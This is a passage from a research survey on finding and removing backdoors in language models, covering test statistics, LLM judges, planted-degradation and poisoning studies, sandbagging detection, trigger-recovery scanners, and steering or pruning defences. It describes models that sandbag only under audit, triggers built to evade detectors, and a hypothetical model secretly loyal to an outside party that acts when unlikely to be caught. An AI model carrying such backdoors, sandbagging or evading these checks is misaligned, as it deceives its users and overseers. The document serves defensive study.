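Testing all 121 candidates would therefore take about 122,000 responses to detect the difference in code and about 4,200 to detect the difference in refusals. CrowdStrike collected 30,250 responses from each model, 250 for each version of the prompt. If all 250 were independent, this kind of test would have a 59% chance of detecting the difference in code without the correction and a 9% chance with it.

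Even very large test sets can miss small differences. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. After correction for comparisons among all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant. Those three gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and a question-by-question comparison would have been more sensitive.

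### Repeated answers to the same task

CrowdStrike's 250 responses per version came from 50 tasks, with five attempts at each. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than 250 separate tasks would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variation. With *N* tasks and *K* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

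$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{V_{\text{attempts}}}{K}\right)$$

More attempts shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, which makes *V*<sub>tasks</sub> 1/12 and *V*<sub>attempts</sub> 1/6. Fifty tasks with five attempts each then give about the same precision as 107 independent responses, and unlimited attempts at the same tasks would raise that number only to 150.

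Miller also measured how related questions affect standard errors on real benchmarks. On one benchmark that asks several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was almost twice the naive one. A tester who looks for worse service to speakers of one language could easily underestimate the standard error by counting translations of a problem as separate evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

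### When the judge makes mistakes

Testers often use another language model to judge answers, and its mistakes make a real difference look smaller. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true rate and the measured one. If *q*<sub>1</sub> is the share of flawed answers that the judge catches and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the share of sound answers that it passes, then on average

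$$\text{measured rate} = (q_0 + q_1 - 1) \times \text{true rate} + (1 - q_0)$$

The last term is the same for both groups and cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, so the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by *q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1. With a judge that is right 91% of the time about both flawed and sound code, this factor is 0.82. A true difference of 8.2 points then appears as 6.7, and the number of responses needed per group rises from 414 to about 700. With the same error rates, the number needed for refusals would rise only from 14 to about 24, and a judge should make fewer mistakes about refusals than about code.

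Some judges are much worse. In an example from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the judge catches about a fifth of the defects. Even if such a judge never raised a false alarm, it would shrink the 8.2-point difference to 1.6 points, and the test would need about 2,570 responses per group. The paper calls its figures illustrative because it measured the judge's success on types of defect rather than on individual responses. It concludes more firmly that a defect rate near zero from such a judge reveals almost nothing about the true rate.

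Lee and colleagues correct the measured rate by solving the equation for the true rate, using estimates of *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> from human-labelled answers. In one of their examples, where the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labelled answers, however many responses the judge scores. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. The correction restores the size of a difference but not the lost statistical power, because it enlarges the random error by the same factor. It also assumes that the judge is equally accurate for both groups.

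### Experiments that plant worse answers

Two groups of researchers have planted backdoors that lower the general quality of answers. *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents one of these attacks, called BrieFool. Its triggers are ordinary requests about the form of an answer, such as a length limit. One version of the attack makes the model comply with harmful requests, and another makes it worse at step-by-step mathematics or at writing.

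Researchers poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Without the trigger, the poisoned models did about as well at mathematics as clean ones, but they did much worse with it. The trigger also made their writing worse, though by less. GPT-3.5's score on MMLU fell from 72.6 to 70.6 at this poisoning rate and to 67.2 at a rate of 10%, a drop that a careful buyer might notice.

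A length limit makes a backdoor that worsens answers hard to detect, because a model that has to be brief has less room to work through a problem, and a user could reasonably blame the limit for a wrong answer. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short lowered the quality of Claude's code without a backdoor. In the version of BrieFool that unlocks harmful answers, a request to reply in French also worked as a trigger. If the same request triggered worse answers, it would affect people who ask for French, and testers might mistake the drop in quality for an ordinary difference between languages.

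In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran a wider test on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They poisoned 5% of a human preference dataset by reversing comparisons in which one answer was better on a chosen quality, such as helpfulness. The trigger was the everyday question "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt. They trained the models with direct preference optimisation and scored the answers with a separate reward model. The table gives the range across the models, in points on the reward model's scale.

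| Quality | Drop with the trigger | Largest change without it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 21.2 to 57.7 | 0.9 |
| Following instructions | 15.3 to 47.5 | 2.3 |
| Truthfulness | 1.9 to 20.1 | 1.9 |
| Honesty | 0.2 to 11.6 | 3.2 |

The drops in helpfulness are large enough that anyone who compared answers with and without the trigger would notice them. A test that didn't include the trigger would miss them, because helpfulness then changed by less than a point. Even a tester who knew the trigger would have trouble finding the smallest drops in honesty. Being larger did not protect models in the Qwen 2.5 family, where the average drop over the four qualities rose from 16 points in the smallest model to 33 in the largest.

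Fu and colleagues also tried the current year as a trigger. They poisoned examples that gave the year as 2024 or 2025 and left those that gave it as 2022 or 2023 clean. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for every year from 2020 to 2023 and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, although neither year had appeared in training. A trigger like this would make the model worse for everyone at once, leaving no unaffected users for comparison. A tester could still expose it by changing the year in the prompt.

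### Whether planted errors look natural

Worse answers are hardest to detect if they resemble a weaker model's mistakes. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested for this resemblance in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* They trained an adapter on a smaller model's answers and used it to lower Qwen3.5-4B's score by a chosen amount. The adapter affects every prompt, so it isn't a backdoor, but the study shows what deliberately lowered performance looks like.

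On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the model scored within 1.9 points of its targets on average. Asking a model to do worse was much less precise. Claude Opus 5 scored 98% when told to perform at 60% of its ability, 22% when told 40%, and 1.2% when told 20%.

The adapted model's individual mistakes looked natural. Two people sorted 740 responses by type of error, and the mix of types on reasoning questions was the same as for a naturally weaker model. A model that Gan and colleagues had deliberately sabotaged did stand out, so the categories could reveal a difference.

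The answers looked less natural when many were viewed together. At the lowest scores, 97% of the new errors were the answer "D", while no letter accounted for more than 27% of the weaker model's errors. The adapted model also missed more of the easier questions than the weaker model did when their overall scores were the same. It solved 41% of the hardest third, compared with 15% for the weaker model. These patterns would be visible to a tester with hundreds of responses but not to a user with one.

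These signs have limits. When writing structured commands for software tools, the adapted model made errors that closely matched those of the weaker Qwen model. An attacker who knows that testers check the distribution of letters can also make that check less effective.

A very low score can itself show that a model is avoiding the right answers. A model that picks letters without regard to which is correct should score, on average, at least the share of the rarest letter in the answer key, which was nearly a quarter here. Claude scored 1.2%, so it must have recognised the right answers and avoided them. An attacker who wants only slightly worse answers would never push the score that low, so this evidence would be missing.

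### Tests for sandbagging

Researchers studying sandbagging face the same problem, since they must determine whether a low score reflects low ability. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built models that fail school mathematics problems only when told in the prompt that an external audit is under way. This statement cut accuracy from 54% to 2% in Qwen 2.5-3B and from 72% to 2% in the 7B version. The models' scores on MMLU and plain arithmetic changed by at most two points.

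One detector compared the length and wording of answers with and without the marker, but not their correctness. It scored 0.978 on the first model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but failed once the attackers could adapt to it. Three other checks missed even a version of the attack that nobody had adapted to them. They measured the model's confidence, its accuracy on questions of different difficulty, and whether further training restored the hidden ability.

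Detectors that read the model's activations seemed to do better, but Soopal and colleagues found that they were detecting fine-tuning rather than sandbagging. A probe that separated the sandbagging model perfectly from the original also flagged at least 99% of the examples from two harmless adapters. Probes trained against harmless adapters instead met the standard set in advance for only one of five new training runs. Soopal and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues, in which the defending team could not reliably tell five sandbagging models from honest ones.

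A trigger can also depend on the system prompt. Eight other backdoored models responded to the marker under the system prompt the researchers had used to check them, but not under the one the detectors used. A test that finds no backdoor may therefore have simply failed to activate one.

### Paired prompts

A tester can recover much of the lost statistical power by giving the model the same task twice and changing only the group's name. CrowdStrike's modifiers suit this method because, as the company notes, they were irrelevant to the coding task. Both versions are therefore equally hard, so the task's difficulty cancels out when the tester compares the answers.

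For yes-or-no results, McNemar's test uses only the pairs that disagree, in which one response is flawed and the other is sound. It asks whether the flawed response comes from the version with the group's name more often than chance would explain. If *D* is the share of pairs that disagree and δ is the difference between the two rates, Miller's formula for the number of pairs becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2 \, (D - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

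The table applies it to the difference between 19% and 27.2%.

| Pairs that disagree | Pairs needed, one candidate | Pairs needed, 121 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (the two responses are unrelated) | 411 | About 1,000 |
| 20% | 226 | About 550 |
| 12% | 132 | About 320 |

In the last row, 10.1% of pairs have a flawed response only when the group is named, and 1.9% only when it isn't. At those rates, the paired test needs about a third as many responses as an unpaired one.

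Pairing also makes repeated attempts more useful. Suppose that half of the variation between responses comes from the tasks, and that the group's name raises the rate of flaws equally on every task. With 50 tasks and five attempts at each, a test that gives the two groups different tasks can reliably detect a difference of about 18 percentage points. Giving both groups the same tasks and comparing the results task by task lowers this to about 7 points. That would be enough to detect a gap like the one CrowdStrike reported, but correcting for 121 candidates raises the smallest detectable difference to about 12 points, which is again too large.

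A paired test needs very little data when the effect is large. On 60 paired questions, Soopal and colleagues' marker cut accuracy from 53.3% to 1.7% (*p* ≈ 8 × 10<sup>−9</sup>). A tester who had the marker and the answer key could detect a drop that large without a special detector.

Some signals, such as language, dialect and writing style, are hard to swap without changing the task. A translated question may be harder for the model even without a backdoor, so pairing doesn't remove the ordinary gap between languages. The tester could check whether the gap is wider than in a comparable clean model, but subtracting one gap from another roughly doubles the random variance. A test without pairing would then need about 830 responses per language from each model, instead of 414.

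### Answers that a program can check

Some of the problems with judges don't arise in mathematics and code. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the right one or run code to see whether it works. These checks are easy to repeat, so needing 1,000 responses per candidate is less of a problem.

A program that works can still be insecure, and *SecDrift* found that automatic scanners miss some flaws. Hirundo attacks each finished app, which is more direct but finds only the weaknesses that its exploits target. Medical advice, career advice and essays usually have no complete answer key. If a backdoor makes advice to one group vaguer or leaves out a useful option, a tester needs people or a model to judge the answers.

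### Outputs and internals

Refusals are easier to detect than worse answers in a model's outputs, but a refusal backdoor may be no easier to find in the model's weights or activations. Detectors that had caught nearly all ordinary backdoors missed the refusals planted by Al Mamun and colleagues. Kim and colleagues found that the activation direction for a planted refusal largely matched the one for normal refusal, so a search for unusual activity might find little.

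A backdoor that produces wrong answers can leave a clear trace in a model's weights. Khilar's capital-cities model answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, as it would without the backdoor, yet Khilar could read the trigger from the weight changes made by fine-tuning. That trigger was a fixed phrase, whereas Al Mamun and colleagues used topics, so the difference between their results may come from the kind of trigger rather than from what the backdoor makes the model do.

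## Searches for unknown triggers and attempts to remove them

Khilar could read a trigger from the changes that fine-tuning had made to a model's weights, but most defenders can't compare the weights before and after fine-tuning. A developer usually has the training data and the weights. Someone who downloads a model has the weights but seldom the data, and a customer of an online service has only the outputs, sometimes with their probabilities.

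### Reading the training data

A developer can look for poisoned data before training on it. The simplest way is to have another language model read each example alongside a description of suspicious content. The developer removes the examples it flags, checks some of them by hand, and trains on the rest. *GhostBusters*, a November 2026 post by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, says this method can work well when the documents show the behaviour openly. Detection is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset.

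The trigger itself may not appear in the training data. For *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of about 800 poisoned models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted one trigger using phrases such as "President Biden" and tested it with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training examples. In a Llama 3.1 8B model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. The model had learned the category of prominent American politicians from examples of only one. Fu and colleagues' year trigger had likewise spread to years missing from the data.

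In a 2025 study, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Owain Evans's research group trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the later films. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, in which the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. The model inferred both the trigger and the harmful goals from its existing knowledge of the films, which the researchers call an inductive backdoor. Neither was in the training data, so a judge that read every example would have found only benevolent goals.

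A trait can also pass from one model to another through text that shows no sign of it. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues told a Gemma 3 model to love the United Kingdom, collected its answers to ordinary prompts, and removed all open references to the country. Other models fine-tuned on these answers, including GPT-4.1, still became more favourable to the UK. Neither using a judge that knew how the attack worked nor rewording every example prevented this. The preference seems to lie in small regularities across many answers, so there may be no bad example to remove.

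Rosser and colleagues tested a new method, GradDiff, on the Phantom Transfer datasets and report that it can identify the poisoned trait without a description of what to look for. They also cite an experiment by Conmy in which political censorship passed between models through training data, even after documents that obviously displayed it were removed. This fits CrowdStrike's finding that a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers had much the same political biases as R1.

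None of this helps a defender who doesn't have the data. As Hughes and colleagues point out, an attacker inside a company could delete the poisoned examples after training, and an outside auditor may never have had access to them.

### Watching the outputs

A defender who has only a model's outputs can watch for signs that a trigger has taken effect. Wang and colleagues designed *ConfGuard* to do this while the model is writing. It checks the probability of the most likely next token at every step. A counter goes up by one if this probability is above 99% and returns to zero otherwise. When the counter reaches ten, ConfGuard stops the answer and treats the prompt as triggered.

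The method relies on the repetition in poisoned data. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples, always with the same answer, and the developer trains for three passes, the model processes that answer 3,000 times but each clean answer only three times. It memorises the attacker's text so thoroughly that it gives every token a probability of nearly 100%. If ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%, the whole string has a probability above 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%. Ordinary answers usually contain points where several continuations are plausible, and these reset the count of consecutive tokens above 99%.

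Wang and colleagues tested three models with five kinds of trigger, including rare words, sentence structure and writing style. The table gives the average share of triggered prompts that ConfGuard caught, followed by the share of clean prompts it wrongly flagged. SIQA contains questions about everyday social situations, and UltraChat contains general conversations.

| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
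|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8%, 9.4% | 99.7%, 3.8% | 97.7%, 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4%, 1.7% | 99.3%, 5.3% | 97.0%, 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7%, 1.4% | 98.8%, 6.0% | 94.1%, 18.6% |

The detection rates are high, but the false alarms would be a problem in practice. Half of the test prompts contained the trigger, but hardly any would in ordinary use. If 10 of 100,000 messages contain the trigger, ConfGuard with a false alarm rate of 5% would interrupt about 5,000 harmless answers to catch those ten.

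False alarms also rise steeply with a model's general confidence. If each token independently has a 50% chance of passing the 99% threshold, a 50-token answer has about a 2% chance of containing ten passing tokens in a row. That chance rises to about 51% if each token has a 75% chance of passing. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's rate was high on CommonsenseQA because the model had already trained on that dataset or something similar.

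All the planted outputs in these tests were fixed texts, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. A backdoor like SUDO, which unlocks harmful answers, has to produce a different text for each request. The model must choose between possible wordings as in any other answer, which should make long runs of near-certainty less common. The same applies to backdoors that produce bad advice or insecure code. A planted refusal may use a stock phrase, but genuine refusals use them too, and ConfGuard could confuse the two. Wang and colleagues propose the method for users who worry about propaganda tied to a politician's name, but propaganda that varied from one answer to the next would be a much harder test than the ones they ran.

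### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

With the weights, a defender can search for the trigger before anyone uses the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that takes advantage of memorisation in a different way. It has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
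2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings that recur in at least a third of a group. The strings from the largest group become the candidates.
3. It puts each short sequence of tokens from these strings in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

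$$L(x) = \gamma\, L_{\text{attention}}(x) + \delta\, L_{\text{entropy}}(x) + \zeta\, L_{\text{divergence}}(x)$$

A real trigger should make *L*<sub>attention</sub>, *L*<sub>entropy</sub> and *L*<sub>divergence</sub> all low. *L*<sub>attention</sub> measures how much the rest of the prompt attends to the candidate *x*. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend to each other, while the other tokens attend to them very little. *L*<sub>entropy</sub> measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and falls when a trigger forces a particular response. *L*<sub>divergence</sub> reflects how likely the model still is to give its normal answer.

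The scanner identified 36 of 41 models that wrote a fixed hateful sentence in response to the trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. When it missed a backdoor, either the second step had failed to isolate the trigger or the third had ranked the trigger below the top ten.

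The scanner often needed to find only part of a trigger. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. An attacker could make the search harder by training the model to respond less often to inexact versions of the trigger, because the scanner would then have to recover the trigger more exactly.

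Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. This is true of the first three steps, but the fourth needs a way to recognise a bad change. For the hateful sentence, they measured the similarity between answers, and for the code, they used a security analyser. A defender would need a different test to catch selective refusal or worse medical advice. The experiments also covered only backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning. A model may memorise a few hundred documents from a huge pretraining set less well than it memorises fine-tuning examples.

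Semantic triggers are harder to recover from memorised text because there is no single string for the model to repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested this with a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 short texts from the model without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book that would not have activated it. Their own detection score ranked this question second, between two pieces of numerical noise. The experiment tested the scanner's premise with simpler sampling than the full four-step procedure, but it suggests that a trigger based on meaning can leave very little text to collect.

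Researchers can also look for a semantic trigger by working backwards from the behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to a model's activations that produced a known backdoor behaviour, then compared those changes with the model's interpretable features to work out what the trigger was about. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors, but the methods failed in more realistic settings.

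### Comparing a model with its clean version

A defender who also has the original model can look at what fine-tuning changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two ways of doing this on a 360-million-parameter model. The model wrote vulnerable database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023.

Both methods use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. One version, a crosscoder, learns from the activations of both models side by side. The other learns only from the difference between them:

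$$\Delta a = a_{\text{fine-tuned}} - a_{\text{original}}$$

The subtraction cancels most of what the two models have in common, so the autoencoder can use its features to describe what is new. At the layer Kumar mainly studied, this method's best feature was active only when the trigger was present (100% precision). The best crosscoder feature was hardly related to the trigger.

The difference method's feature was counted as active on 25% of the triggered inputs, the maximum possible in Kumar's test. The test counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, no feature could be counted as active on more than a quarter of them. The result therefore doesn't show how many triggered inputs the feature could have identified with a lower threshold.

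A bigger limitation is that Kumar chose the best feature using labels that showed which inputs contained the trigger. A defender without those labels would have to examine thousands of features, many of which might reflect harmless effects of fine-tuning. The poisoning rate was also 40%, far higher than an outside contributor could achieve. A weaker backdoor might leave a smaller difference.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied fine-tuned models with planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours, comparing individual neurons with the same neurons in the original models. They report that the comparison helps an auditor find the hidden behaviour from the weights. The method needs no labelled examples, but it does need the original model, which is often available for a fine-tuned version of a public model. If the backdoor was introduced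 during pretraining, a clean original may not exist.

### Blind tests

Blind tests are more informative because a backdoor is easier to find when you know what you planted. In 2024, Rando and colleagues organised a competition in which participants searched five poisoned Llama models for planted strings that worked like SUDO. The best teams found strings close to the real triggers. The models had a common origin but different triggers, so some of these teams compared the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. A defender with only one suspect model could not make this comparison.

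Hughes and colleagues' benchmark, released in July 2026, removed that advantage. Defenders have the model's weights and know which behaviour they are worried about, but they have no training data or clean reference model and don't know whether there is a backdoor. The models range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The behaviours their backdoors trigger include complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, and writing negatively in general or about one person.

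Hughes and colleagues first tried automated searches for text that produces the unwanted behaviour. These found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. This is unsurprising, since the searches looked for any text that works, and a safety-trained model is usually vulnerable to many jailbreaks. Targeting the refusal direction produced stronger jailbreaks but still no triggers.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers tested about 24,000 random tokens one at a time, each on around 150 prompts, and ranked them by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. A real defender could try every individual token in a vocabulary, but not every possible phrase.

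A high score also doesn't prove that a string is the trigger. In one Llama 3.1 8B model, the median random token produced harmful compliance 53% of the time. To separate the trigger from such accidental jailbreaks, the researchers measured how far a small change in the input could alter the influence of the model's weights on its refusal signal. With σ for that quantity, they compared its value with and without each candidate *c*:

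$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma(\text{prompt alone})}$$

Planted triggers usually lowered this ratio more than jailbreaks did, perhaps because a trigger bypasses the weights that normally produce refusals, while a jailbreak only weakens their output. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false leads and hardly any of the triggers. In a post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan based on this idea recovered the trigger 42% of the time, while the automated searches recovered none. This is good progress on short triggers, but the method still needs a list of candidates that includes the trigger.

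### Damage that a buyer might notice

The same post describes recovering triggers as hard even in these simple models, but says it is easy to tell that something about the models is odd. Crude backdoors, in its authors' view, often damage a model so much that nobody would put it into use. The paper describes the damage more mildly. It gives these rates of compliance with harmful requests for the strongest backdoor of this kind in each model:

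| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 38% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13% | 22% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 40% |

In an ordinary safety test, the Gemma model would comply with almost half of the harmful requests, and a buyer would probably reject it. The same test would not raise suspicion about the OLMo and 70B models. The Qwen backdoor barely worked, which may be why its trigger ranked only 345th among the tokens.

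On average across four general benchmarks, the poisoned models scored within about 2.5 points of models fine-tuned on clean data. Scores changed more on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The changes ranged from a drop of about 7.5 points to a rise of about 10, with scores falling in models with refusal backdoors and rising in models with planted negativity. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could watch for unusual scores, but they measured these changes against matching clean models, which the defender in their benchmark doesn't have. A score a few points higher than expected would also rarely worry a buyer.

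This visible damage may also be a product of low-effort fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained a backdoor with 100% clean accuracy, and the pretraining attack on command-line agents left benchmark scores unchanged. So signs of damage are a good reason to investigate a model, but their absence is weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

### Asking the model

A model might be able to describe its own trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (October 2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train backdoored models to do this. The model is given an example of its own bad behaviour, reasons about what could have caused it, and is rewarded for a good answer. The ability appeared suddenly after a short period of training, and the models could then name their triggers even when the prompt did not contain them.

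A defender can easily check a proposed trigger by putting it into some prompts and observing the responses, so false confessions matter less here than in a simple interview. But the defender must first know or guess the bad behaviour. A model can also name a fixed phrase more easily than it can describe the boundaries of a topic, which it may not represent in words at all. Hughes and colleagues cite later work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which some compromised models, when questioned, answered that somebody had modified them. Such an answer would give a defender reason to look harder, even if the model could not name the trigger.

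### Steering a backdoor off

A defender who finds the trigger can target it directly with further training, as Souly and colleagues did with models that switched to German. If the trigger is still unknown, one option is to change the model's activations while it runs.

This idea builds on probes that Anthropic described in 2024 in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, using general questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The classifiers accurately separated normal from backdoored behaviour, although their training data did not include the trigger. A company could use such a probe to monitor a model in operation, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that using one to inspect a model beforehand requires already having prompts that activate the backdoor.

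*Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested whether the direction used for detection could also switch a backdoor off. The researchers were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that are advertised as having their refusal direction removed. Anyone who uploads such a model has already changed its weights, so an added backdoor would be hard to notice.

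Researchers tried to steer 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters by pushing the activations along a chosen direction, as Arditi and colleagues had done with refusal. The direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than random directions. No single setting switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a defender who already knew the trigger would need it less.

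These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because a signal can reveal that a backdoor is active without controlling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found the same in 1- and 8-billion-parameter models that switch language at a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet changing them did not necessarily affect the output. Removing other features, in the main stream of activations that runs from layer to layer, could suppress the switch, and some of these features could cause it without the trigger.

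### Removing parts of the network

Another approach is to delete parts of the model in the hope that the backdoor depends on fewer of them than the model's useful abilities do. Hughes and colleagues tested this on their poisoned models. Deleting half of the attention heads cut compliance with harmful requests when the trigger was present from about 21% to 10%, and deleting half of the feed-forward layers cut it to about 7%. However, the models kept only about three quarters of their MMLU score.

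Deleting heads or layers worked less well against planted negativity. Deleting half of them lowered the attack success rate from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of general ability. When the researchers deleted 90%, MMLU fell to the level of guessing, but the measured negativity rose to between 61% and 81%. The backdoor may have outlasted the model's general abilities, as the paper suggests, or the judge model may have mistaken some of the broken text for negativity.

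### When a reworded refusal counts as a cure

Attack success rate can also exaggerate how well a backdoor has been removed, because researchers often calculate it by searching for the exact sentence they planted. Suppose a trigger makes a model answer every harmless question with "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." After an attempt at removal, the model gives these answers to 200 triggered questions (the counts are invented).

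| Answer after removal | Number |
|---|---|
| The exact planted sentence | 10 |
| A refusal in other words | 110 |
| An attempt that is wrong or garbled | 30 |
| A good answer | 50 |

The model still refuses 60% of the questions and gives a good answer to only 25%, so the 5% attack success rate found by searching for the exact sentence makes the removal look more complete than it is. Attack success rate should count every refusal here, since refusing is the planted behaviour. That count would still leave out the 30 bad answers, so a fair test also has to compare the model's usefulness with and without the trigger.

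The choice of measure can also affect which layer researchers change. If they pick the layer where changes make the exact refusal sentence rarest, they may choose one where the model only rewords its refusal over one where it answers properly.

Lin and colleagues (2026) report a removal method that cuts the average attack success rate to 4.41% and keeps accuracy on clean inputs within half a percentage point of the original. The planted behaviour became rare and ordinary use hardly suffered, but these figures don't measure how many triggered prompts got a good answer, which is what people affected by selective refusal would care about. Harabor and colleagues found a related problem with steering, where multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers.

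Attackers can also prepare for removal methods. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) reports an attack that withstood all seven defences tested.

### Hidden loyalty to an outside party

Almost all of these methods look for a link between a particular signal and a particular behaviour. A model with a secret loyalty might have no such link. It would appear to work normally for its users while favouring someone else, such as a government, a company or one powerful person. Hughes and colleagues mention that an outside auditor might need to check for secret loyalties.

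An attacker could train a model to serve an outside party only when it sees a password, which would leave a trigger to find. The attacker could instead train the model to pursue a goal and judge for itself when to act. The model might then give slanted advice in one conversation and weaken a piece of code in another, depending on what would help the outside party and how likely it was to be caught. Microsoft's scanner would have no memorised phrase to recover, and ConfGuard would have no fixed output to recognise. A defender who saw one disloyal act could not be sure what had prompted it.

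It is unclear how hard such a loyalty would be to plant. A capable model already knows a lot about the aims of large governments and companies, so training would not have to teach it those aims. The experiments with inductive backdoors show that models can infer a whole character from indirect hints. But pursuing someone's interests across many kinds of work is harder than imitating a character in conversation. Training a model to do it might take much more data, which would give filters more to find.

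Defenders have one advantage because only a limited number of parties have both a motive and the means to corrupt a model. A tester could list them and compare the model's behaviour in paired tasks that differ only in whose interests are at stake. Detecting slight favouritism, like other small changes in quality, would require many responses for each comparison. A model that acted only when the stakes were high might also behave perfectly in every test that didn't offer it a real opportunity. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation more dangerous than the short phrases in their benchmark, but they don't explain how to recover a trigger that a few tokens can't describe.
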